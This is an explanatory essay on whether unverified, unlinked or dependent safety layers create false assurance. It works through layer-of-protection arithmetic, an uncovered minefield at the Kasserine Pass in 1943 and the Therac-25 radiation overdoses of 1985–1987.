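# Whether unverified or unlinked safety layers create false assurance in safety-critical systems

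## What a safety layer is and when trust in it is misplaced

A safety layer is a measure meant to prevent a particular harm, or to limit it if earlier measures fail. Engineers usually use several layers in sequence, so that a later one can catch a fault that gets past an earlier one. They call this defence in depth.

Most houses have a few simple safety layers. Care at the stove makes a fire less likely, a smoke alarm wakes the household if one starts anyway, and a clear way out and the fire brigade limit the harm. Each of these can fail. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, a report by the National Fire Protection Association, found that in fires large enough to trigger an alarm, hardwired alarms operated 94% of the time and battery-powered ones 81%. When an alarm didn't operate, the most common reason was a power problem, often a dead or missing battery. A dead alarm looks the same from the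 floor as a working one, so a household can go to bed unprotected without knowing it, and may take less care because the alarm is there.

### From trenches to chemical plants

Defense in depth began as a military idea. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces it to early commanders who delayed an enemy's advance with several lines of defense instead of relying on one strong line. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, gives it a later origin in the deep systems of connected trenches and strong points that the French and German armies used in the First World War.

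Engineers on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, borrowed the phrase "lines of defense" for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. These lines included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. The last was a backup to the backup shutdown system, and using it would have wrecked the reactor to save the operators. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have first appeared at Hanford in 1958. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress.

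The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 extended the concept to cover what happens after the main safety systems fail. By 1996, when an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, the concept had five levels. First, careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation. Second, control systems catch deviations early. Third, engineered safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers foresaw. Fourth, plant staff manage accidents that go beyond those. Fifth, off-site emergency services protect the public from any radioactive material that escapes.

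The chemical industry developed a more numerical version, layer of protection analysis, which is based on a single multiplication. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), attendees at a 1997 conference on process safety agreed that the method needed a book, which came out in 2001.

### The arithmetic of layers

A layer's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not act when needed. If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of these probabilities. For example, two independent layers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred.

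Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a worked example from a draft international standard. A reactor makes polymer in batches. If its condenser loses cooling water, the pressure can rise until a plastic column bursts and releases flammable vapour. The plant had lost cooling water once in 15 years, which the analysts round up to once in ten, or 0.1 times a year. Three layers stand in the way:

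- A controller shuts off the steam when the reactor gets too hot (failure on demand 0.1).
- An alarm on the cooling-water flow prompts an operator to shut off the steam by hand (0.1).
- A relief valve releases the pressure (0.01).

The analysts add a factor of 0.1 for the chance that something is there to ignite the vapour, and another 0.1 for the chance that a person is nearby. The expected frequency of the accident is then

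0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0000001 per year,

or once in ten million years. No single layer in the sum works more than 99 times in 100.

In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained that this approach is attractive because engineers can derive a very low chance of disaster from faults common enough for their rates to be known from experience. They can count how often relief valves stick, for example, without having to watch a plant for ten million years. But Rasmussen added that the faults must be causally independent. The IAEA group similarly argued that where levels are few or depend on one another, each has to be far more reliable, and the data that might show such reliability are hard to get.

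### Linked, verified, independent

The small figure this calculation produces is only as reliable as its assumptions about each layer. The draft standard lets analysts count a layer only if it cuts the risk at least tenfold, protects against one particular hazard, works dependably, does not rely on the other layers and can be tested regularly. Three properties matter most in judging whether a layer deserves trust, and the polymer reactor can illustrate the loss of each one while everything else stays the same.

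A layer is *linked* when its trip or alarm reliably causes the protective action it is there for. The cooling-water alarm only makes a noise, but the analysts give it credit because an operator is always in the control room and can close off the steam. If the operator went home at night, the alarm would no longer protect the plant, even though the sensor still worked and the test records were in order. Even a staffed alarm may have a poor link. Frederickson's table of typical values puts the failure rate of a trained person at 1 in 100 without stress and between 1 in 2 and certainty under stress. Physical security has the same problem. Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, points out that fences and sensors detect an intruder or slow one down, and that both functions need a response. Designers who do not want to depend on a person can fit an interlock, a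 link built into the equipment that makes a dangerous action impossible unless a safe condition holds.

A layer is *verified* when a test, an inspection or a proof has shown that it works in the state in which people rely on it. Staff at the plant remove the relief valve once a year to test it, and in 15 years they have never found it blocked. These yearly checks, called proof tests, are the reason for the valve's good score. An identical valve that nobody has checked since it was installed may be just as sound, or it may be full of polymer.

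When the code-hosting company GitLab (2017) had to recover a lost database, it found that none of its five backup and replication techniques was working reliably, and that the storage meant to hold one set of backups was empty. The staff had to use a copy that was six hours old. These were hidden failures, faults that show only when someone tests the layer or needs it, and they had gone unnoticed for lack of a check.

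Layers are *independent* when they fail together no more often than they would by chance. The analysts count the cooling-water alarm as a separate layer because it runs through a different controller from the one that regulates the steam. If both functions ran on one controller, each may still work and have a test certificate, but a single fault in the controller would disable both. In the worst case, the pair would fail one time in ten instead of one time in a hundred, and the accident that the analysts expect once in ten million years would be ten times as likely as they estimated.

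A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables several layers at once. The cause can be a shared component, but it can also be a fire or flood, which the IAEA group warned can both start an accident and disable the means of dealing with it. A single design error can also cause such a failure, as can a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on every pump. A person can be the shared part as well. In its slides, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2016) questions the independence of an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor to detect danger.

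Safety layers are less likely to fail together if they are separated by distance or walls and differ in design. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship, which is less likely to lose all power with four engines than with one, and less likely still if some are diesel and some nuclear steam. The benefit of a given mixture is harder to estimate, and the IAEA group listed common-cause effects and software reliability among the things that probability studies assess badly. In later guidance on small modular reactors, the IAEA again asked for adequate independence between the levels.

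### Why good layers hide bad ones

Adding safety layers can hide faults, a problem Rasmussen called the fallacy of defence in depth. In a system with many layers, a single fault usually has no visible effect. He contrasted this with driving through Paris in the rush hour, where people survive because every mistake has an immediate effect and they correct it. If a technician leaves a safety valve shut in a well-protected plant, the plant runs as before, so the fault goes uncorrected and others accumulate. The longer each fault remains, the more likely it is that several will be present at once. Rasmussen concluded that finding faults sooner would improve safety more than making them rarer.

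People can also learn to neglect a safeguard when nothing usually goes wrong without it. *Effects that Defeat Risk Reducing Measures* (Busby and Hughes, 2003) examined 50 accident reports from oil and gas drilling and identified 116 barriers that were present or should have been. In one accident, an object fell because a side plate meant to hold it was open. The assembly usually stayed together without the plate, and Busby and Hughes inferred that the crew had learned that closing it was unnecessary. Because their sample consists entirely of accidents, it can't show how often barriers fail, and they note that barriers work more often than not.

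### False assurance

False assurance occurs when someone believes a safety layer gives more protection than it does, and acts or fails to act because of that belief. A useless layer doesn't create false assurance if nobody relies on it, as with a broken sprinkler that everybody has forgotten about. Nor does a weak layer if people know how weak it is. A household that trusts its battery-powered alarm to work about four times in five, and keeps the stairs clear in case it fails, has an accurate belief about an imperfect device.

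Smoke alarm statistics show how easily a safety layer that failed can be mistaken for one that gave false assurance. The blog Metroforensics (2015) gave a death rate of 1.94 per 100 home fires where an alarm was present but did not operate, much higher than the rate in homes with no alarm. This is a raw comparison, and homes with non-working alarms may differ from homes without alarms in who lives there and how their fires start, so it doesn't show that people died because they trusted the alarms.

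Among smoke alarms that malfunctioned in home fires from 2012 to 2016, 43% had missing or disconnected batteries, according to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*. People mostly remove the batteries because of repeated false alarms. Whoever removed them knew the alarm wouldn't work, but a guest might still rely on it.

A survey by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission comes closer to measuring the belief itself. Of the households that thought all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one with a fault, the Northern Plains Independent reported. Presumably the belief led those households at least to leave old batteries in place. The figure does not show whether they also took more risks with fire.

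The drilling reports describe a filling operation with an automatic cut-off, which the designer had added as a second layer of safety for the odd occasion when the operator's attention lapsed. The operator noticed the cut-off and concluded that there was no need to stand by, since it would end the job anyway. Both understood what the device did, but the operator treated it as a replacement for the attention it was meant to back up. Busby and Hughes observe that such devices are typically not reliable enough for that role.

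In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards at nuclear sites may produce less security, because errors can affect all the guards at once, guards can leave the work to one another, and people can overcompensate by taking greater risks when they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of these three hypotheses. Matthew Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added further mechanisms of the same kind, but thought the argument showed only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

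### When a layer does more harm than none

Bunn's objection is fair, and answering it requires weighing the protection a layer gives against the carelessness it encourages. Two numbers are enough for a first answer. Let m be the share of dangerous events that the layer lets through. Let k be the factor by which belief in the layer multiplies exposure, the number of dangerous events that reach it.

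Suppose that without the layer 100 dangerous events a year would end in harm. With the layer, and with everyone behaving as before, 100 × m of them do. If people behave as though they were protected, the number is 100 × k × m. The layer is therefore worse than no layer at all when

k × m > 1.

If a poor layer lets through 80% of events (m = 0.8) and people who believe in it expose themselves 50% more (k = 1.5), the product is 1.2, and 100 harms become 120. With a good layer (m = 0.1) and the same k, the product is 0.15, and the 100 harms become 15. There might have been only 10 without the extra exposure, but there would have been 100 without the layer. A dead layer stops nothing (m = 1), so any added exposure only adds harm.

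The condition also implies that a layer becomes harmful once it increases exposure by more than a factor of 1/m. Safety+Health reported a 54% lower risk of dying in home fires where working alarms were present. If the alarms caused all of that reduction, m is 0.46, and people would have to cause more than twice as many fires to cancel the benefit.

If belief in one layer leads people to drop another, k can be far greater than two without anyone being reckless. The filling operation illustrates this, using numbers from Frederickson's table. If an attentive operator misses the stopping point once in 100 fillings and the cut-off fails once in 10 demands, together they allow one overflow in 1,000 fillings. Once the operator walks away, every filling depends on the cut-off, so k is 100, m is 0.1 and the product is 10. The tank then overflows once in 10 fillings, compared with once in 100 before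 the cut-off was installed. The IAEA group's rule against this kind of substitution was that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant with one of them missing.

How large k gets in practice has to be determined from experiments and accident records. Accident records tend to document the hardware better than what people believed about it. An investigator can take a valve apart and see that it was stuck, but what people thought of the valve survives, if at all, in logs, memos and testimony. Without that evidence, an investigator can establish that a layer did not work, but not whether it misled anyone. Four questions help keep these findings separate: what people believed about the layer, what was true of it, who acted or failed to act because of the belief, and what check, made beforehand, would have shown the gap between belief and fact.

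## An undefended minefield near the Kasserine Pass, 1943

In military engineering, an obstacle is anything in the terrain that slows a force down, such as a river, a railway embankment or a minefield. The U.S. Army field manual *Combined Arms Obstacle Integration* (1994) opens with the rule that obstacles rarely have much effect on an enemy unless the defenders also cover them with fire, which means having weapons ready to hit whoever stops there. The Army illustrates the rule with a minefield that American soldiers laid across a road near the Kasserine Pass in Tunisia during the Second World War. The minefield was an unlinked layer because no weapon covered it, so an enemy who reached it met no response.

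### Why an obstacle needs guns behind it

An obstacle such as a minefield gives the defender time. A column that meets one has to find a way around it or halt while engineers clear a lane through it, which soldiers call breaching. While the column is halted in a place the defender chose, the defender's gunners have longer to find targets, and more targets in one spot.

Suppose clearing a lane takes 20 minutes and a defending gun can hit one vehicle every two minutes. The attacker may lose ten vehicles during the halt. If the gunners also hit the engineers, the clearing takes longer and the losses grow. Without the gun, the attacker loses only 20 minutes, and the next column can use the cleared lane without delay.

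The Army distinguishes four effects a commander may want: disrupting an attack, turning it aside, slowing it inside a chosen area or blocking it. All four require obstacles and fire together, and *Obstacle-Integration Principles*, a chapter of the same manual, explains how to combine them. To turn a column, for example, the defenders tie one end of the obstacle to impassable ground and concentrate their fire there, since a breach at that end could undo the operation. When the aim is to block a route, the first task of the troops watching the obstacle is to stop anyone from breaching or bypassing it. Commanders judge success by whether the advance stops rather than by how many of the enemy they kill.

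Defenders also have to watch a minefield before the battle. The U.S. Army prescribes patrols and constant observation, partly because a small enemy party could otherwise open a lane in secret. The defenders might then discover this hidden failure only when tanks came through. If a patrol finds a lane, two or three mines laid by hand can close it.

Mines and guns that depend on each other form a single layer, like the cooling-water alarm and the operator in the polymer plant. If the mines halt a column nine times in ten and the guns are ready nine times in ten, the combination works 81 times in 100 and fails 19 times. Two independent layers with the same success rates would fail only once in 100. Real mines and guns each do some good alone, so their true failure rate would lie between these two figures, but a planner who counted them as two separate layers would still expect too much of them.

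### The mine-laying party

In February 1943, German and Italian forces under Field Marshal Erwin Rommel were driving American troops back through western Tunisia. The Kasserine Pass, about a mile wide at its narrowest point, was one of the gaps the Axis forces could use to reach the Allied rear. The manual dates the minefield to February 1942, which must be a mistake, since American troops did not land in North Africa until November 1942. *Rommel's Thrust Through Kasserine Pass*, a chapter of the Army's official history, dates the episode to the night of 18–19 February 1943.

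At about 7.30 that evening, an engineer lieutenant received orders to supervise laying a minefield in front of an infantry battalion on the northern side of the pass. He set off with two non-commissioned officers and a truckload of mines. One of the battalion's companies was supposed to provide men to lay the mines and tell him where to put them.

According to the manual, he reached the company's command post at 11.30 p.m.; according to the official history, he arrived after midnight. Nobody there knew where the working party was, where the minefield should go or what part it was to play in the defence. The company's executive officer told him to drive down the road towards the enemy, saying that someone was undoubtedly waiting for him there, but he found nobody. He returned at 1.30 a.m. and insisted on speaking to the company commander, who had been asleep and who promised him forty men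 under an infantry lieutenant who would show him the site. The lieutenant arrived at 3.30 with twelve men and did not know where the mines were to go.

The engineer had to choose the site himself. He had never seen the ground in daylight, so he couldn't make sure that American weapons covered it, and none did. He also had to teach the men how to lay and arm mines. Their short-handled entrenching tools were of little use on the road or in the rocky soil beside it. To finish before dawn, they scattered the mines on the surface across the gap of about 100 yards between a hill on one side of the road and an embankment on the other.

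According to the manual, when the first Germans arrived, their engineers quickly removed the mines from the road, and the force continued without coming under American fire. The official history's account of the working party stops earlier, with the laying of the mines.

The U.S. Army argues that even this minefield could have been useful if weapons had covered it. Rifles and artillery might have devastated the German engineers as they worked on foot, and a single antitank weapon might have done the same to tanks halted behind the mines. That is plausible, but the mines were also unburied. Buried mines would have taken longer to find and might have destroyed a vehicle first, even with nobody watching. The weather could also have broken the link between the mines and the weapons covering them. *Rommel's Thrust Through Kasserine Pass* describes the whole area as blanketed in mist that morning,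 and a gun aimed at the road would have helped little if its crew couldn't see the Germans or know when they had reached the mines.

The failure of this one minefield did not open the pass to Rommel. American troops held him there throughout 19 February, and the pass did not fall until the following afternoon.

### Minefields under fire

The Army's contrasting example comes from the Korean War. In August 1950, an American infantry regiment was defending a stretch of the Taegu–Sangju road known as the Bowling Alley against a North Korean force with more armoured vehicles. The Americans laid antitank mines close enough to their positions to cover the minefield with small arms. They also aimed their artillery and mortars at it in advance, so they could hit it without finding the range during an attack.

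When the North Koreans attacked, they would stop their tanks and send infantry forward to clear a path. Once the infantry reached the mines, the Americans fired on them with machine guns, artillery and mortars, while American tanks and antitank weapons fired at the halted vehicles. In one night engagement, by the U.S. Army's count, the defenders destroyed 18 tanks, four self-propelled guns and many trucks and personnel carriers, and suffered light casualties.

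The two stories illustrate the rule well, but they are weak evidence of how often it holds, because the Army chose them to teach it and they differ in much more than covering fire. The regiment in Korea had tanks, prepared artillery and mines in a place it had chosen for them, while the lieutenant at Kasserine had twelve untrained men and a few hours of darkness. To test the word "rarely", we would need to count covered and uncovered minefields and record how long each one held up an attacker.

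The official history describes a few more cases, which nobody selected to make this point. On 19 February, the German 21st Panzer Division was advancing on Sbiba, another gap in the same mountains, when it met a narrow belt of mines across the road. It readily cleared a path through, firing artillery at the higher ground ahead in case Allied troops were there. A short distance further on, it reached a second, much better laid minefield within range of British artillery, and the main column stopped. An armoured battalion tried to go round to the east. By the end of the day the division had lost ten to twelve tanks, and its commander had not sent in his infantry.

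This comparison is closer than the one between Tunisia and Korea, because the same division met both minefields on the same road within hours. But the second field was better laid as well as within artillery range. American gunners also had a good view of the tanks and fired more than 100 concentrations at the attackers, so the mines account for only part of the result.

Covering fire could also fail. On the road to Tébessa, at the Kasserine Pass, the Germans lost five tanks on 19 February at a minefield that American troops were defending with machine guns, antitank weapons and artillery. The next day German tanks and infantry got through the mines on that road, and the American command sent its artillery further back. The day's delay still mattered because Allied reinforcements were using it to reach the battlefield. *Rommel's Thrust Through Kasserine Pass* reports that Rommel believed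 on 20 February that these reinforcements would deprive him of the chance to exploit a breakthrough if the attack lasted into the night.

### What an obstacle costs its owners

A minefield that fails to stop the enemy can still block a counterattack by the unit that laid it. The U.S. Army warns that obstacles that don't fit the commander's plan of movement are a hindrance until someone breaches, bypasses or clears them. Soldiers can also die on their own side's mines if nobody has told them where the mines are.

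On the morning after the first day's fighting, a British detachment sent light tanks forward on the northern side of the pass. Its commander would have needed to know whether the lieutenant's mines still lay ahead. The manual reports no Allied losses to these mines, but when one officer picks a site in the dark, other units may well not hear about it.

To limit this danger, the Army restricts who may lay obstacles and where. Commanders below division level need permission from above. Senior commanders mark out the zones where their subordinates may build, and can forbid obstacles along a supply road or a planned counterattack route. Units also have to report and record what they lay. After the Gulf War of 1990–1991, clearing the obstacles in Kuwait took years, largely because the Iraqi forces had not kept accurate records of their minefields. The mines caused numerous military and civilian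 casualties after the fighting ended, even though no guns covered them and they no longer protected anyone.

This harm adds a term to the test for when a layer is worse than none. The condition k × m > 1 counts only the dangerous events that get past the layer. Let c be the harm the layer itself causes, as a fraction of the harm there would be without it. The layer is then worse than none when

k × m + c > 1.

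Suppose an unwatched minefield prevents only 2% of the losses that enemy attacks would cause (m = 0.98), but causes its own side losses equal to 5% of that total (c = 0.05). Even if nobody takes extra risk because of it (k = 1), the sum is 1.03, so the minefield does net harm without misleading anyone.

### Dummy minefields

Armies sometimes build obstacles that they know are useless as barriers, which the Army calls phony obstacles. Examples include minefield markings where there are no mines, or a shallow trench with a bank of earth that looks like an antitank ditch. Phony obstacles take few resources to build and confuse enemy scouts and engineers about where the real obstacles are. An attacker may waste time and equipment clearing empty ground.

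A dummy minefield works only if the enemy believes it is real, so American doctrine recommends using one only after the enemy has learned to be wary of mines, usually by encountering real ones. Attackers who stop at a dummy minefield are as good a target as they would be at a real one. A marked but empty field with guns behind it might therefore have delayed the Germans at Kasserine more than real mines lying in plain view with no guns covering them.

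The defending commander, however, must know that the minefield is a dummy. He can then place his troops accordingly, and the deception does little to weaken his defense. If a new unit takes over the position and its commander's map shows the minefield without noting that it is a dummy, he may leave that stretch of the line thinly held. The unchanged fence and signs would then create false assurance among the defenders.

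### Whether anyone relied on the mines

The minefield near the Kasserine Pass failed as a safety layer, but the account does not show that anyone trusted it. The engineer lieutenant had little reason to, because he knew that the mines were unburied and that he had not been able to arrange covering fire. The manual does not record what the infantry commanders believed about the minefield the next morning, or whether it changed where they placed any soldiers.

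The overall plan for the pass comes closest to showing reliance on the mines. Colonel Moore, an engineer officer who organised the first defence, had about 2,000 men for a line of almost three miles, and *Rommel's Thrust Through Kasserine Pass* says he intended to fight behind a triple belt of mines across the roads. If he accepted a thinner line because he expected the mines to hold, and they were not what he expected, that would be false assurance. But his plan also called for machine guns, small arms and three batteries of artillery, and nothing in the history suggests he would have asked for more men without the mines.

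Colonel Stark, who took command on the morning of 19 February, found the plans only partly carried out and soon realised that too few troops were on the heights. That evening he still hoped to hold the pass, but he asked for tanks, tank destroyers, infantry, artillery and air support. The extent of this request suggests that he did not think mines had closed the road.

An order moving a platoon elsewhere because the road was mined would be enough to change this verdict. A message to headquarters reporting the road as blocked would at least establish the false belief. Without such evidence, the minefield is an example of wasted effort that may also have endangered the side that laid it.

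The American command knew that minefields should be covered by fire. On the same night, the corps commander, General Fredendall, ordered the 1st Armored Division to lay minefields at Kasserine and two other passes and to cover the passes with artillery. But the lieutenant had nobody on the spot whose job was to make sure a weapon covered his mines. In April 1999, the U.S. Army's *Engineer* magazine addressed this problem with the idea of ownership. Engineers lay the obstacle, but the company that will watch over it owns it from the choice of site onwards, and has to know what effect it should have and which weapons will produce that effect. Before the truck was unloaded, the lieutenant could simply have asked the infantry which of their weapons could hit the chosen stretch of road and who would give the order to fire.

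## The Therac-25 radiation machine and its missing interlocks, 1985–1987

There is much better evidence of what people believed about the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, than about the minefield at Kasserine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer told staff at several of the clinics that it could not have done so. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and government files.

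### Two beams from one machine

A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons and aims them at a tumour. Electrons can treat shallow tissue directly. To reach deeper tissue, the machine fires them at a target, which gives off X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, designed the Therac-25 to do both. A turntable rotated different equipment into the path of the beam:

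- For electron treatment, magnets spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration.
- For X-ray treatment, the target produced the X-rays and a cone-shaped flattener evened them out.
- In a third position, called field-light, a mirror and an ordinary light showed the operator where the beam would fall. The beam was meant to stay off.

The flattener absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs an electron current about 100 times that of electron treatment. If the machine produces that current while the target and flattener are out of the beam, the patient can receive a huge dose in less than a second. Leveson and Turner identify a turntable in the wrong position as the basic hazard of machines with two modes in their article's sidebar, *Turntable Positioning*.

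AECL and a French company, CGR, had already built a two-mode machine, the Therac-20. Its computer only added convenience, and the machine could run without it. Separate protective circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam and kept the beam off if it was not spreading properly, regardless of the computer's commands. Mechanical interlocks protected the rest of the machine.

AECL decided not to duplicate all of these devices on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The new machine still had circuits that cut the power after certain hardware faults. But one program now positioned the turntable, chose the beam settings and checked that everything was in place, so a single programming error could both create a dangerous combination of position and settings and keep the check from catching it.

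### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, although a small part of the body can survive a higher dose. The doses below are estimates, because clinics that later re-created the faults measured very different amounts.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
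|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The patient lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | She died of her cancer in November; had she lived, she would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | She needed surgery and skin grafts, and was left with scars and a minor disability |
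| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | He became partly paralysed and died of complications five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's re-creation | He died of the overdose three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill, he died in April of complications related to the overdose |

AECL installed only eleven Therac-25s. Leveson and Turner traced the two Tyler overdoses and the second one at Yakima to particular software errors. Nobody can establish which error, if any, caused the other three accidents, though Leveson and Turner thought software probably caused the one at Hamilton.

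### How a quick correction got past the software

The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads of electrons. The overdose came about in six steps:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, since most patients had X-rays, and skipped through the remaining entries with the return key. When the cursor reached the bottom line, the program recorded that data entry was complete.
2. A set-up routine read the "x", loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting a series of magnets that steer the beam. This took about eight seconds.
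3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom line before the eight seconds had passed.
4. The set-up routine should have looked for such changes throughout the delay. A programming error made it stop looking after the first of several short waits, so it missed the correction.
5. Another routine did read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
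6. Once the magnets were ready, the set-up routine consulted the record from the first step, found that data entry was complete and handed over to the next phase. The program never returned to the beam settings.

The turntable was now in position for electrons, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. The program apparently did not compare the two. The operator's screen showed the corrected entry, "verified" next to the other settings, and the message "beam ready", so she turned on the beam.

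The machine soon shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The ion chamber that measured the dose could not accurately measure such a concentrated beam and gave a low reading. This was a common-cause failure, because the beam that injured the patient also prevented the machine from detecting the overdose.

In the second Yakima accident, the program contained the right check but skipped it. The program checked the turntable only when a certain variable was not zero. Each time the set-up routine ran, it added one to this variable. The variable was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

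The routine ran several hundred times during an ordinary set-up. The operator happened to give the "set" command just as the variable reached zero, while the turntable was still in the field-light position. The beam came on at full energy with only a mirror in its path. That position had no ion chamber, and the console showed no dose. AECL later corrected the error by giving the variable a fixed nonzero value.

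### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the centre's Therac-20 had the same fault. The centre used the machine for teaching, and whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week. The trouble then disappeared for months.

Borger found that the students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Certain sequences of corrections triggered the programming error that had led to the overdoses at Tyler, and this blew the fuses. AECL had reused routines from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25 software. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam off, so the only damage at the centre was blown fuses.

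The same error occurred on two machines, and the hardware interlocks stopped the beam on one of them. This is unusually good evidence for the interlocks' value, though it doesn't show that they would have caught every fault. The case also illustrates what Rasmussen called the fallacy of defence in depth. The fuses on that machine had been blowing ever since the centre acquired it, but because nobody was hurt, the programming error remained hidden until people had died elsewhere.

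Years of safe operation on the Therac-20 were therefore poor evidence that its software would be safe in another machine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless let AECL sell the Therac-25 under a procedure in which a firm shows its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

### The numbers behind the assurance

AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 in March 1983 using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining errors out of the analysis. They also noted that software does not wear out, and attributed computer errors to faulty components or random disturbances such as stray particles.

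The errors at Tyler and Yakima were part of the program and needed only the right timing to occur, so they could happen even though software does not wear out. The analysts excluded such errors and, without justifying either number in their report, gave the computer a probability of 1 in 100 billion of selecting the wrong energy and 4 in a billion of selecting the wrong mode.

Testing could not have justified them either. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, and when they questioned him he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. As a rule of thumb, if a system gets through n hours without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that it fails less often than about 3/n times an hour. Even if all 2,700 hours were free of dangerous faults, they would support a limit of only

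3 / 2,700 = about one failure in 900 hours.

If the figure of 4 in a billion is per treatment, AECL would have needed about 750 million treatments without this failure to support it in the same way. Those treatments would also have had to resemble real use, including the fast corrections that experienced operators made.

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position. It changed the switches and the software that read them, and told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. But AECL admitted in its final report to the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

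Leveson and Turner suggest that AECL may have reached this figure by combining the small probability of a switch failure with the failure probabilities of the other interlocks. If so, AECL multiplied probabilities as the polymer plant's analysts did, and applied the method to a cause it had not confirmed. The Canadian radiation authority and a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic both recommended a device to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer, but AECL did not install one at the time.

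### Who relied on the assurance

After the first overdose at Yakima, in December 1985, the patient developed striped reddening on her hip. The staff looked for other causes and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. When they asked AECL, it replied in February 1986 that no malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases. By then AECL knew about the Hamilton accident, and the Marietta patient had sued.

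The staff recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed the patient was overdosed because AECL had added safety devices, and he cited the improvement of five orders of magnitude. The devices gave the staff false assurance, which was part of the reason they stopped looking for a fault in the machine. They reconsidered only in 1987, when another patient developed a burn with the same pattern. A better investigation in early 1986 might have led to a warning before the Tyler accidents, but AECL had already failed to find the true cause at Hamilton and might have failed again.

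The Tyler clinic stopped using its machine the day after the March accident. AECL's engineers tested it for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and one of them reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient. The physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled AECL telling him it knew of no other overdoses. AECL suggested an electrical fault instead, but an independent firm found none. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient.

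The clinic had checked the wiring and the machine's calibration as well as relying on AECL's word, but these checks tested the wrong explanation. After the second accident, Hager and the operator repeated what she had typed until they could make "Malfunction 54" appear. Within two days AECL had reproduced the fault too, after Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. The clinic's staff were therefore able to run a decisive test themselves once they seriously suspected an overdose.

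Operators also had reason to ignore the warnings. Many faults caused only a "treatment pause", which an operator could clear by pressing one key, up to five times in a row. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the warnings. Her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

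At Tyler in March, the operator pressed the key to proceed, as usual, after the first "Malfunction 54". The patient was already trying to get up, and felt a second shock in his arm. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Habit may have influenced her as much as any belief that the machine was safe, since every earlier stop had caused only inconvenience. Clearer messages might have helped her. AECL's manuals did not explain the malfunction numbers or indicate that they could mean danger to a patient.

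The software checks were probably better than no checks. For example, they blocked treatment when the settings in the room did not match those at the console. The damage came from treating them as a replacement for hardware interlocks. When a Vancouver clinic added its own interlock to monitor the current, AECL called it redundant, but the other users disagreed.

### Whether software could have been enough

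Leveson and Turner argue that software doesn't have to be perfect to be used in dangerous machines. Software can compare many settings at once, and programmers can build in checks for errors elsewhere in the program. Hardware can also be faulty. While investigating the Hamilton accident, AECL found that one broken circuit could make the turntable's position ambiguous, and that a locking pin could engage with the turntable far out of place.

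The best argument for a hardware interlock on the Therac-25 is that engineers could have tested it more easily than the software checks. They could have held the turntable in the wrong position, commanded the beam to turn on and seen whether it stayed off. If the interlock worked, it would keep the beam off whichever software error had caused the mismatch. To test the software checks as thoroughly, they would also have had to try many sequences of keystrokes at many speeds. Ed Miller, an FDA official, doubted that testing would find every error that depended on precise timing, and concluded that designers must prevent a failure from becoming a catastrophe.

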